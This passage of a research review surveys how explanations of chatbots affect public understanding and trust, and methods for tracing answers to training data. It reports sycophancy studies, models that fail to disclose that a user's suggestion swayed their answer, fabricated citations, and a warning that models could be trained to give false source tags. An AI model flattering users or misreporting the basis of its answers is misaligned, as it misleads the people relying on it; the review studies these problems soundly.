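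Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes some. Unlike a non-significant result, this can be evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With the packets on both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, answers about how good AI will be at teaching.

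A single reading session can change people's opinions, at least when the text argues for a conclusion. In a test of this, another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative. They also became less confident in safety testing, though this change is less certain because the questions on that topic differed before and after reading.

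Chen and colleagues' companion video claimed that language models can connect with people, while Hou and colleagues' edited packets changed only the wording around the same facts. This difference helps to explain why only Chen and colleagues found an effect of human-like language. The two experiments also measured different things, which could be another reason, but Stone (2025) offers a partial check in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*. Stone gave 529 people news stories that used either human or computational metaphors, then asked about mental capacities, as Chen and colleagues had. The choice of metaphor made no difference to the answers. Wording alone probably has little immediate effect, although years of exposure to it might have more.

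How human a chatbot seems and how much people trust it are also partly separate. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's behaviour instead of what people heard about it. Instructing it to be more competent raised trust by as much as 2.3 points on a seven-point scale but had no significant effect on how human it seemed. Greater warmth made it seem more human and raised trust by about 0.6 points. The largest difference in trust between Chen and colleagues' video groups was under half a point. People's experience of a chatbot may well affect their trust more than a description does, though the comparison is rough because the least competent chatbot was bad on purpose. Descriptions can still matter. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*,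 Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) found that changing people's expectations of a single chatbot could make it seem more trustworthy.

### Lessons that change behaviour

Of the experiments on videos, multiple replies and wording, only the one with Theta measured reliance. It suggests that learning how a language model works does little to change how people describe chatbots or how they behave, apart from the stronger reaction to contradictions. But a five-minute video is very little teaching, and some evidence suggests that other kinds of information can change what people do.

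*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that participants relied less on an AI after learning about values it might have. Such values might slant the AI's text, which gives a writer a reason to use less of it. However, a writing task has no right answers, so lower reliance doesn't mean that people caught more mistakes.

Lessons about AI have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson helped students better manage their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint, co-written by Aru, whose title says that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Both findings can be true, because a student may ask better questions and still believe a wrong answer.

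Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that teaching people can also improve the advice a chatbot gives them. They studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Participants worked on a ranking task with a chatbot over several exchanges, and their errors often carried over into its advice, which made both the advice and their final results worse. Training in AI literacy and prompt writing reduced the direct copying of participants' wrong rankings and improved the advice, but did not stop their errors from influencing the chatbot. The benefit came at least partly from what people typed, so a test that uses only prewritten responses, like the one with Theta, could not detect it. Because the training combined general knowledge with practical skills, the study also can't show whether the benefit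 came from knowing the mechanism.

Users might gain more from learning where a particular model tends to go wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose giving the public simple reports on how a model is likely to behave, since a score of 85 per cent on a technical benchmark means little to most users. Researchers could test this by making a chatbot like Theta wrong more often on one subject and telling half the participants which subject.

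## Proposals to explain answers to the public by their training data

The videos and reading packets in those experiments described AI in general. Another approach explains individual answers by showing people the human work the model learned from. The best-known advocate of this idea is Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works as a scientist at Microsoft but doesn't speak for the company.

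### A collaboration among the people behind the data

Lanier argued in *There Is No A.I.*, an April 2023 essay in The New Yorker, that a large model is best understood as a collaboration among the people whose work it learned from. He compared GPT-4 to a version of Wikipedia that holds much more text and blends it statistically. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he granted that calling AI a collaboration and calling it a new entity are technically equivalent, but he prefers the first because he thinks it makes the technology easier to use and control.

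Lanier doubts that anyone can explain a model by finding ideas or intentions inside it, since nobody can define an idea precisely enough to look for one. But people produced the training data, so an explanation could point to them. If a user asked why a chatbot had turned mean or manipulative, Lanier would reveal the examples from which it learned the behaviour, perhaps a soap opera or a piece of fan fiction. The user could then react differently, and the developer could adjust the training data. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a recorded talk, describes a "provenance calculation" that would give the relative influence of specific inputs on a result. The essay leaves the method to future research.

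Lanier's doubts about looking inside the model are now less convincing than the rest of the proposal, because Anthropic's experiment with the Dallas question showed that researchers can find at least some intermediate steps. But such work explains how a model combined two facts, while Lanier wants to know where the model got them.

Lanier calls the wider programme data dignity. It is older than today's large models, and began as an alternative to people giving away their data in return for free services such as search. Its three aims, which he usually presents together, are public understanding, credit and payment. In one of his examples, a parent asks an AI system for an animated film of their children in an oil-painting world of talking cats. The system might calculate that certain painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers were essential to the result. It would acknowledge them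 and might pay them.

The three aims require different information. Credit requires the right names, and payment also requires a way to divide the money. Understanding may require neither, because "this resembles fan fiction" could explain a chatbot's outburst even if nobody knew who wrote the story. A list of forty little-known painters might credit them fairly, but the parent might learn almost nothing from it about how the film came about.

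Lanier's statements in 2026 mostly concern credit and payment. Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026) reports an April lecture in which he compared naming contributors to citation in science. He said that naming them is fair and that people would lose their hold on reality without it. In May, on Foresight Institute's podcast *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, he argued for an economy in which people earn money from their contributions to AI. He considers a universal basic income, the usual alternative, unstable. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) describes Lanier's June appearance on the StarTalk podcast, where he said that the black box contains only people, in the form of their data and work, and that problems such as hallucination become more manageable once developers accept this.

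The only evidence Lanier offers that his view helps users is anecdotal. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a December 2025 podcast from Beauty at Work, he says he advises Microsoft customers to stop treating a chatbot as an oracle and ask it what has worked for other people. He reports that they get clearer answers. If they do, the better prompt could be the reason, whatever the customers believe about AI. They also didn't see any training data.

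### Models that cite what they learned from

In *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) make a narrower proposal with a different purpose. They want a model to point to the parts of its training data that support what it has written, just as teachers expect students to support what they write. In some circumstances they would make this a legal requirement. They give the example of a conversation in Hebrew about the effects of drinking too little water, in which ChatGPT could not point to its sources and instead gave a general account of its training on books, websites and articles.

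The proposal calls for a citation only when a sentence states an objective fact and its content doesn't obviously come from the user's own text, as it would in a translation. In one example, a chatbot says that penguins can jump up to six feet out of the water, then adds that it thinks elephants can do the same. Only the penguin claim gets a citation, because the rule treats the elephant claim as subjective. But whether elephants can jump is also a matter of fact, so a chatbot could avoid having to support a false claim by putting "I think" in front of it.

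Shaier and colleagues expect citations to let users quickly check whether a statement is true and read more about subjects that interest them. Citations would also credit the writer of any passage the model had copied. The researchers argue that good citations could make AI systems more trusted and more trustworthy, because people judge a claim partly by who is behind it.

To build such a model, developers would record where each training text came from and train the model to produce citations for its statements. Further checks would establish whether the cited text supports the statement and is credible and up to date. For example, a page naming Barack Obama as the current US president was once correct but is now out of date.

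Chatbots that search the web can already provide links, but Shaier and colleagues see four problems with search. It is slower, it needs constant access to the documents, it works poorly in languages with little good text online, and it doesn't make the model itself easier to interpret. The last point seems to conflict with the rest of their paper, where they say that a cited text need not be the reason for the model's output, as long as it supports the output. Such a citation justifies the output but reveals no more about how the model reached it than a web page found afterwards would.

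Lanier, by contrast, wants to identify the training data that caused an answer. Suppose a model repeats a myth that it picked up from a much-copied joke. His provenance calculation should identify the joke, while a citation system like the one Shaier and colleagues propose should find no credible text that supports the myth. Both results would be useful to the reader, but a tool that provides one won't necessarily provide the other.

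### Four premises, and the objections to them

Neither proposal sets out the case for public understanding step by step. If training data is to serve as a causal explanation that helps people judge answers, the argument needs four premises:

1. A chatbot's answer depends on particular training items that someone could in principle identify.
2. Some method can find those items.
3. A lay person who sees the items can read them correctly.
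4. Reading them improves the person's judgement of the answer.

Proposals for credit and payment depend only on the first two premises. So does Lanier's suggestion, in his USC Annenberg essay, that developers turn off the influence of malicious or incompetent sources, since this would work without showing lay people anything. Shaier and colleagues don't need the first premise, because they ask only for a text that supports the answer.

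A chatbot's answer often may not depend on any particular item in its training data. Many pages say that Austin is the capital of Texas, so removing any one of them would not change the answer, even though the answer depends on all of them together. Post-training makes answers harder still to trace. If a reply is long because trainers tended to prefer long replies, the cause is thousands of small judgements, and no passage of text would show it.

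Lanier replies that the accounting doesn't have to include everyone. In the New Yorker essay, he separates the billions of people who made "ambient" contributions, such as to a model's grammar, from the few who mattered especially to one result. Data dignity could begin with those few and later expand to more people through unions, guilds and similar groups. This is a reasonable way to start paying painters, but it is less helpful to someone who asks an everyday factual question, because the answer may have no special contributors. The proposal is better suited to explaining a model's odd behaviour, and perhaps obscure facts that only a handful of texts mention.

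Shaier and colleagues consider it impractical to find an answer's sources by comparing every statement with potentially millions of articles, so they want the model to write the citations itself. But they note that models built for scientific writing, such as Meta's Galactica, often cite documents that don't exist. They therefore propose checking each citation after the model writes it, which means examining one document instead of all of them. Lanier admits that the technical problems are serious and offers them as a challenge to researchers, but he doesn't propose a solution.

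Even a method that traced answers to their training data perfectly might find text that a developer shouldn't show. Shaier and colleagues worry that a model could cite a patient's medical records. Lanier accepts that privacy should sometimes come first, though he expects that openness about origins will usually be better.

People will interpret a training item through the ideas they already have about chatbots. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database, as many people in the Searchlight poll did, will probably think a displayed passage is the page the chatbot consulted. They may also take it as evidence that the answer is true, although a provenance calculation would have picked it only because it affected the output. Lanier's comparison with scientific citation encourages this mistake, because scientists choose most references to support a claim. Their readers also often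 know enough to check those references.

He could reply that people would read the items correctly once they thought of the model as a collaboration, but nobody seems to have tested this. His favourite comparison, Wikipedia, may work against him because people go there to look things up. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he gave the example of telling users that a strange chatbot was "parodying" a soap opera, which could mislead them because parodying sounds deliberate. Shaier and colleagues' automatic checks on a source's date, credibility and bias would tell readers whether a text is any good, but not how it is connected to the answer.

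Shaier and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection. They warn that people are more likely to trust a statement simply because it has a citation, and are unlikely to open every citation to check. If they are right, showing training items could lead people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. People might also reject a correct answer because the model had learned it from a disreputable website.

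They hope that a model that cites its training data would push developers to clean up that data until every cited text was trustworthy by default. That would remove some errors, but a model can also combine accurate texts into a false statement. For example, a model could learn to write invented cases like those in *Mata v. Avianca* from nothing but genuine court decisions. Showing the lawyers those genuine decisions might have made the invented cases look better supported.

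The UnHerd interviewer asked Lanier whether calling AI a human technology was just a way for people to comfort themselves. He answered that the view is demanding, because it requires engineers and regulators to do much more than they have done. His reply addresses the charge of complacency but leaves open whether users would judge answers any better. His example of the hostile chatbot is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on deciding whether a statement is true. Learning that a chatbot's insults resemble fan fiction could help a person upset by them, even if it would be useless for checking a fact.

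### What polls about credit measure

The public seems to favour naming sources. In February 2024 Pew Research Center asked 10,133 US adults whether programs such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E need to credit the sources they rely on. Fifty-four per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no, and about a third weren't sure. Support was higher for each of seven specific examples. It reached 75 per cent for information that matches a journalist's work nearly word for word, and was 67 per cent for text that imitates a living author's style and 60 per cent for a summary of facts about the US population.

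Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults about AI in February 2026, but the results it has released don't include the question about credit. Other polls ask about something slightly different, and organisations with a stake in the answer commissioned them:

- Talker Research questioned 1,200 US internet users in April 2026 for WordPress VIP, a website platform. Forty-two per cent said they distrust AI answers that don't clearly show where they came from.
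- InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults for the publisher. Sixty-seven per cent of the British public thought companies should pay for the content they use to train AI, and 9 per cent thought they should not.
- Music Week's *BPI survey reveals fans want greater transparency over AI-generated music* covers a survey for the British record industry's trade body. In it, 72.7 per cent agreed that an AI system should clearly list any music it had used for training.

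Of these, only the music survey asks directly about disclosing training data. Pew's phrase "the sources they rely on" could mean training data or web pages, and people who want to see those sources may be satisfied with a link.

The polls asked what AI companies ought to do and did not test what people understood, so they are not evidence that credit improves understanding. People can have good reasons for supporting credit that are unrelated to their own judgement of a chatbot's reply, such as fairness to authors. Fairness would explain why support in the Pew survey was highest for near-copies of a journalist's work. It explains less well why 60 per cent wanted credit for population figures, which don't involve a writer's style or phrasing. Some of those respondents may have wanted a way to check the numbers, but Pew's published results don't include their reasons.

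A company could satisfy the music fans by publishing a list of every song in its training data, but the list would not explain any particular new song. Even people who want sources so that they can check them may not use them. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a Reuters Institute survey in six countries, found that only a third of people said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28 per cent said they rarely or never did.

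## Technical methods for tracing an answer to its training data

To show people the training data behind an answer, someone first has to find it. Outsiders usually can't search for it because companies often keep their training data secret.

A training passage may share an answer's wording, contain facts that support the answer, or have helped cause the model to give it. A passage may do all three or only one. Each tracing method tests mainly for one of these relationships, and people can easily mistake the result for evidence of another.

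### Searching for shared wording

The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe a tool that searches this data for parts of a reply. It highlights stretches of the reply that also appear word for word in the training data, and lists the documents that contain them. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, from both pretraining and post-training. The tool works in seven steps:

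1. **Sort the corpus.** Developers build an index in advance. It lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows, so all the places where the text reads "Austin is the capital" sit next to each other, as in a dictionary. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the part of the list that remains.
2. **Find the longest match from each position.** For each token in the reply, the program looks up where the rest of the reply would fall in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries always shares the longest opening with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match. A match can't continue past a full stop or line break, or start or end partway through a word.
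3. **Remove contained matches.** Suppose a reply includes "Austin is the capital of Texas and a lively city". If the search from "Austin" matches as far as "Texas", the search from "is" will find the same passage without its first word, and the program discards it. If the search from "Texas" matches "Texas and a", the program keeps that match because it extends further.
4. **Keep the most unusual matches.** The program multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a match. With invented frequencies, "of the" might score 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and "Space Needle" 0.0001 × 0.00001, or one in a billion. Long matches and rare words get the lowest products. The number of matches kept is 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the reply, rounded up. For a reply of 458 tokens, 5 per cent is 22.9, so the program keeps the 23 matches with the lowest products.
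5. **Retrieve documents.** It fetches up to ten snippets for each match, picking ten at random if there are more. The 23 matches can therefore produce at most 230 snippets.
6. **Merge.** Overlapping matches become one highlight, and snippets from the same document become one entry.
7. **Rank and colour.** The program ranks documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. It compares each document with the user's question and the reply together. Brighter colours mark more relevant documents.

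In a test on 98 conversations with replies averaging 458 tokens, search and retrieval took an average of 4.46 seconds, not counting merging and ranking.

Liu and colleagues also scored the relevance of the documents from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a page on heart attack symptoms would score 0 and a page on a symptom specific to breast cancer would score 3. GPT-4o scored the final version of the tool, giving the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. About 63 per cent of top documents scored at least 2, so more than a third were too general or off the topic. A human expert gave an earlier version 1.90 and 1.43, slightly higher than GPT-4o's scores for that version. The scale measures only whether a document is about the right subject, so a page that spreads a myth about breast cancer symptoms could score 3.

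The main example of a use for OLMoTrace is fact checking. OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data. A user could open the document, read the words in context and often follow a link to the original web page. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it.

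The example and the warning are compatible if the user treats the match as a lead and judges the page as they would any other web page. The display makes this difficult, because a highlighted sentence beside a document with the same words looks much like a citation. The search also favours pages that agree with the chatbot, because it looks for the chatbot's own words. It will find pages that repeat a false claim and usually miss pages that correct it in different words.

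A match is also weak evidence that the matched text caused the answer. If thousands of pages contain the sentence about the Space Needle, the ten that the program picked may have had no special effect on the model. In another example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase there or from any other text that contains it. A match is stronger evidence when the wording is long and rare, which is why the fourth step favours such matches.

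Small changes of wording can hide a source from search methods. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on computer code, which programmers and chatbots often reuse with its parts renamed. The researchers took fragments from a collection of 100,000 code samples, replaced some repeated names with random strings, and checked how highly each search method ranked the original sample. A method scores 100 if the original always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

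For fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 44.3 and the researchers' own method scored 89.6. Their method first finds 100 candidates with broadly similar code, then compares many short pieces of each with the fragment. A renamed part affects only a few of these pieces, but it breaks a word-for-word match in two. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of seven tokens, by 26.1 to 10.5, because fragments that short rarely contain a renamed part. The comparison seems to have been somewhat unfair to OLMoTrace, because all of its test fragments came from the altered set, while only about half of those for the researchers' method did. But this can't explain most of the gap at 60 tokens, since increasing the amount of renaming sixfold lowered the score of the researchers' method by only four points.

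The fragments came from the collection itself, so each had an original to find, whereas a chatbot's code may have no single original. Gurioli and colleagues therefore present their results as candidate sources, and don't claim that the model memorised a sample just because it is similar to the model's code.

### Estimating what would change if a passage were missing

A more direct way to test whether a passage caused an answer is to remove it, train the model again and see if the answer changes. Doing this for each of billions of documents would take too much computation to be practical. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied influence functions, a technique from statistics, to modern machine learning. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a training item.

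The estimate relies on loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts something. For a language model, the loss on an answer is low when the model considers that answer probable. The influence of a training item *z* on a test item *t* is:

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*, *θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *θ* is the list of the trained model's weights.
- *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the loss on the training item, and *L*(*t*, *θ*) is the loss on the test item.
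- ∇*L* is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. The formula uses its inverse, *H*⁻¹.
- ᵀ means that the first list is turned on its side, so that multiplying everything together gives a single number.

*I* is the rate at which the test loss changes as the training item's weight increases. With *n* training items, each has a weight of 1/*n*, so removing one changes the test loss by about −*I*/*n*. If removing the item raises the loss, the item had been making the answer more likely.

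The calculation is easy to follow for a model with a single weight, *θ*. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6, and the model predicts *θ* for all of them. Let the loss on an item *z* be half the squared error, ½(*z* − *θ*)². The average loss is lowest when *θ* is the mean, 3. The gradient for any item is *θ* − *z*, and *H* is 1.

The test item is a new number, 4. The model predicts 3, which gives a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of −1. The table compares the estimate with the result of removing an item and recalculating the mean.

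| Item removed | Gradient of the item | Influence *I* | Estimated change in test loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −3 | −3 | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| 1 | +2 | +2 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Including the 6 had moved the guess closer to the right answer, and including the 1 had moved it further away. The estimate for the 6 is a little low because the formula assumes a tiny change, and removing one number in ten is fairly large.

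Koh and Liang made the same comparison with a simple program that recognises handwritten digits. They removed 500 influential training images one at a time, retrained the program each time, and found that the estimates closely matched the real changes.

The calculation takes much more computing power for large language models. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it. The crudest approximation leaves the Hessian out and just compares gradients, while more careful ones, such as K-FAC, keep a compressed version of it. The gradients also take a lot of computing power, because each training item has its own gradient, with one number per weight.

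Researchers can now run tracing calculations on large models, but they still have to choose a small part of the training data to examine. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several approximate tracing methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four high-end graphics processors. Each run covered 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in total. The training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct are more than 17 million times larger than that.

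The result is also harder to interpret for a large model. The formula assumes that training has settled at the one set of weights with the lowest loss, which is true of the toy model but not of a language model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that influence functions for neural networks approximate a different quantity. Roughly, they estimate how the finished model would shift if someone nudged it away from one item while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to where they were. Retraining is also partly random, so even removing an item and retraining the model can give different results from one run to the next.

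In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on models whose training data they controlled. They trained small models in pairs, one on the full data and the other on the same data without any sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. One of the facts was that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. If only the first model knew the fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. They then tested whether three versions of influence functions would pick out those sentences from a sample of five million.

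The sentences with high influence were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself. How often they did depended on the method, the size of the model and what it had learned. The largest models were trained on 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth as many as OLMo, so the results may differ at full scale.

Sindlinger and colleagues also review earlier studies of larger models, in which influence methods were no better at finding a page to display as the source of an answer. In one study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another, plain BM25 word search was better than an influence method at finding text that stated the fact. The influence scores in both studies could still be right, because a text can affect an answer without stating it, for instance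 by teaching the model how sentences about capitals are usually worded.

Similar wording may be a poor guide to which training texts influenced an answer. *STRIDE* (2026) trained models of up to 1.38 billion weights on 256 different subsets of the pretraining data and measured how the choice of data affected 500 test items. A word-overlap method's predictions had a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.10 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Random variation in training lowers every method's score in such a test, but the result is still a reason to doubt OLMoTrace's assumption that training texts with matching words are likely to have influenced the answer, although OLMoTrace looks for longer matches than this method did.

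Even a correct influence score can pick out a text that means little to a lay person. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found in *RelatIF* that the most influential items are often mislabelled or unusual, because such items affect the whole model. The same items also recur across predictions. When the researchers listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images, the 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images. Dividing each item's influence by its overall effect on the model raised that number to 26,430 and brought up more typical examples. Barshan and colleagues argue that typical examples explain predictions better to ordinary users, while the unusual ones are more useful for repairing the model. However, the adjusted list no longer shows which items had the largest effect.

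### Ranking documents by whether they support the answer

Jaron Lanier proposed calculating which inputs influenced a result. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), which he co-wrote, instead ranks a collection of documents the model has learned from by how likely they are to contain the facts in a given answer.

To test such rankings, the researchers needed facts with a known origin. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, and named the collection FakeWiki. They then further trained nine open models, each with about 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on the articles. If a model could then answer a question about an invented town, it had probably learned the answer from FakeWiki.

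The test also includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and style but remove or change the facts needed for the answer. For a question about when an invented town was founded, an anti-document might keep the town's name and history but change the founding date. A similarity search would rank it highly, although it doesn't support the answer.

The main method trains a separate program to compare answers with documents. The program turns each answer and document into a list of numbers, based partly on the language model's internal activity. It learns to give an answer and its true source similar lists, and to give anti-documents and other wrong candidates lists that differ from the answer's. The researchers trained it on 80 per cent of the articles and tested it on the rest.

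The table shows how often a correct source was among the top ten documents, averaged over the nine models. For comparison, it also gives the result for the best of eleven ordinary search methods, chosen separately for each model and question type.

| Type of question | Best ordinary search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
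| With many words swapped | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The improvement is large, especially since comparing against the best rival each time favours ordinary search. But the absolute success rates are low for a tool that the public might use. On average, nearly half of the lists did not contain the source, and for indirect questions more than four in five did not. A user looking at ten plausible documents could not tell whether the source was among them.

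Answers to everyday questions could be even harder to trace. FakeWiki has a few thousand articles, each with some rewritten versions, while a real model learns from billions of documents. Each invented fact also comes from one article and its rewrites, so it has a correct source, which widely known facts often lack. Li and colleagues state that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definite claim about what caused the answer. They present the method as an aid for human auditors, who would inspect the documents before drawing conclusions.

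### Training a model to report its own sources

Shaier and colleagues suggested that a model could learn to name its sources. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this for developers, in which the model names a dataset instead of a document. The model is trained on each example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other adds a special marker before the question and a tag after the answer naming the example's dataset. Later, a developer who adds the marker to a question gets a reply with a tag, while ordinary users see no tags.

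The researchers tested this on two models of about 8 billion weights and five datasets, including medical questions, facts about fictional authors and common misconceptions. On new questions, the models gave the right tag about 96 per cent of the time. Developers could also name a dataset and have the model refuse questions related to it. The model did so almost every time, without refusing other questions. Developers could use this to quickly limit the effects of a bad dataset before retraining the model.

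The high score doesn't establish that the named dataset caused the answer. A separate, much smaller model that sorted the finished answers by dataset was right about 98 per cent of the time. Medical answers look different from answers about fictional authors, so a model can learn to recognise the type of content without any access to what caused its answers. Mo and colleagues reply that tagging remained accurate when they converted two of the datasets to multiple choice and restricted answers to a single letter, which left almost no text for text-matching methods to compare. But the tagging model also received the question, which might be enough to identify the dataset. A stronger test would be to leave out a dataset, retrain the model and check whether the answers tagged with that dataset change.

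Developers also have to build the method into a model during training, and nobody knows whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. Someone could train a model to give false tags, which would make invented information look well sourced. The name of a dataset would mean little to a lay person, though a plain description such as "medical questions and answers" might be useful.

A model can also learn to report which parts of the prompt affected its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) introduced a method for this called CREDIT. The method uses removal tests on the prompt, not on training data, where such tests are very hard to carry out. For example, if a user writes "I think the answer is Austin", the researchers ask the question again without that remark to find out whether it mattered.

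They ask four more times without the user's suggestion. The suggestion counts as influential if the model agreed with it at first but gives the same answer at most once in those four tries. It counts as not influential if the model did not follow it at first, or if the model gives the same answer at least three times without it. They leave out cases where the model gives the answer exactly twice. The model should credit the suggestion if and only if it was influential.

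The researchers scored each model by averaging two rates: how often it credited a user's suggestion that had influenced its answer, and how often it correctly left out one that had not. A model that always or never credits the user would score 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited influential suggestions in at most 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

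CREDIT trains a model on its own answers, with a final line corrected to match the result of the removal test. After this training, four open models scored 0.85 to 0.90, up from 0.49 to 0.80. The training has to target the final answer, which is the part users read. One model that had learned to admit influence in its written reasoning scored 0.74 there, but its final answers stayed at 0.50. The gains carried over only partly to kinds of information the training had not covered.

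These reports could be useful to someone who wants a second opinion, because a chatbot that agrees only after the user has given their view adds no independent evidence. But the reports still contain errors, and one of the trained models was wrong in about one in six cases across several types of information. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people act on the reports, and they warn that a user might trust an answer too much if the report lists nothing that the model relied on. Even when such a report is correct, it means only that the answer came from the model's training, which may have taught it something false.

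### Who would use these methods

Researchers designed most of these methods for developers or auditors, and the one study of potential users weakly supports that choice. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care, human resources and self-driving cars. Six built AI systems and four used them, and none had heard of training-data attribution.

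The developers spent much of their time on data and thought that attribution could help them find the cause of a model's mistakes. The users were mainly concerned with how far to trust the system. Nguyen and colleagues report that training data was "generally not interesting" to users, and conclude that developers are the main audience for attribution.

That conclusion about users rests on very few people. Two human resources workers who used chatbots were not interested, and a third user, in health care, was curious about how the system worked but had no time to look into it. In these 2023 interviews, the participants discussed an idea rather than trying a tool. People who find training data dull in general might still want to see where one surprising answer came from.

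A follow-up survey included 31 people who had built models but no lay people, so it doesn't settle the matter. Each participant examined mistakes by two imaginary systems, one that identified birds and one that scored credit applications, and chose what information about the training data to see. In 64 per cent of choices they asked for ten training items, the most on offer, and nobody asked for just one. They said that seeing several items gave them a better overview and let them check their ideas about the mistake. They disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether it was most useful to know the effect of removing an item, relabelling it or giving it more weight.

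The preference for groups of documents may apply to lay people too, since a single odd document is easy to misread. But developers usually know what they are looking for and can test a suspicion by changing the data, while a lay person has only the answer and the documents on the screen.

Outsiders also depend on the company that made the model to use nearly all of these methods (last column of the table). None of the methods can trace behaviour to a training passage if the model learned it from rewards alone.

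| Method | What it finds | What it is evidence of | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | Documents that contain parts of the answer word for word | Resemblance | The full training data, with a sorted index |
| Gurioli and colleagues' code search | Code similar to a fragment, even if some names differ | Resemblance | The training code, with a searchable index |
| Influence functions | Training items whose removal would probably change how likely the answer is | Cause, but only as an estimate | The model's weights, the training data and a great deal of computing power |
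| DataDignity's trained ranker | Documents likely to contain the facts in the answer | Support | The candidate documents, the model's internal activity and practice examples with known sources |
| DebugLM | The dataset that the answer most resembles | Resemblance to a dataset; possibly cause | Control over the model's training |
| CREDIT | Whether information in the prompt changed the answer | Cause, but only within the prompt | The ability to train the model further; users need only the reply |

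## Two cases in which developers explained odd behaviour by training

In spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how training had led their models to behave oddly. Developers are best placed to write such accounts because they can inspect the training data, the rewards and the unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI explained a harmless verbal habit and Anthropic explained an alarming test result, but neither company traced the behaviour to a particular document.

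### Where the goblins came from

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that the company checked the model for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A word can still be rare after such a rise, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed.

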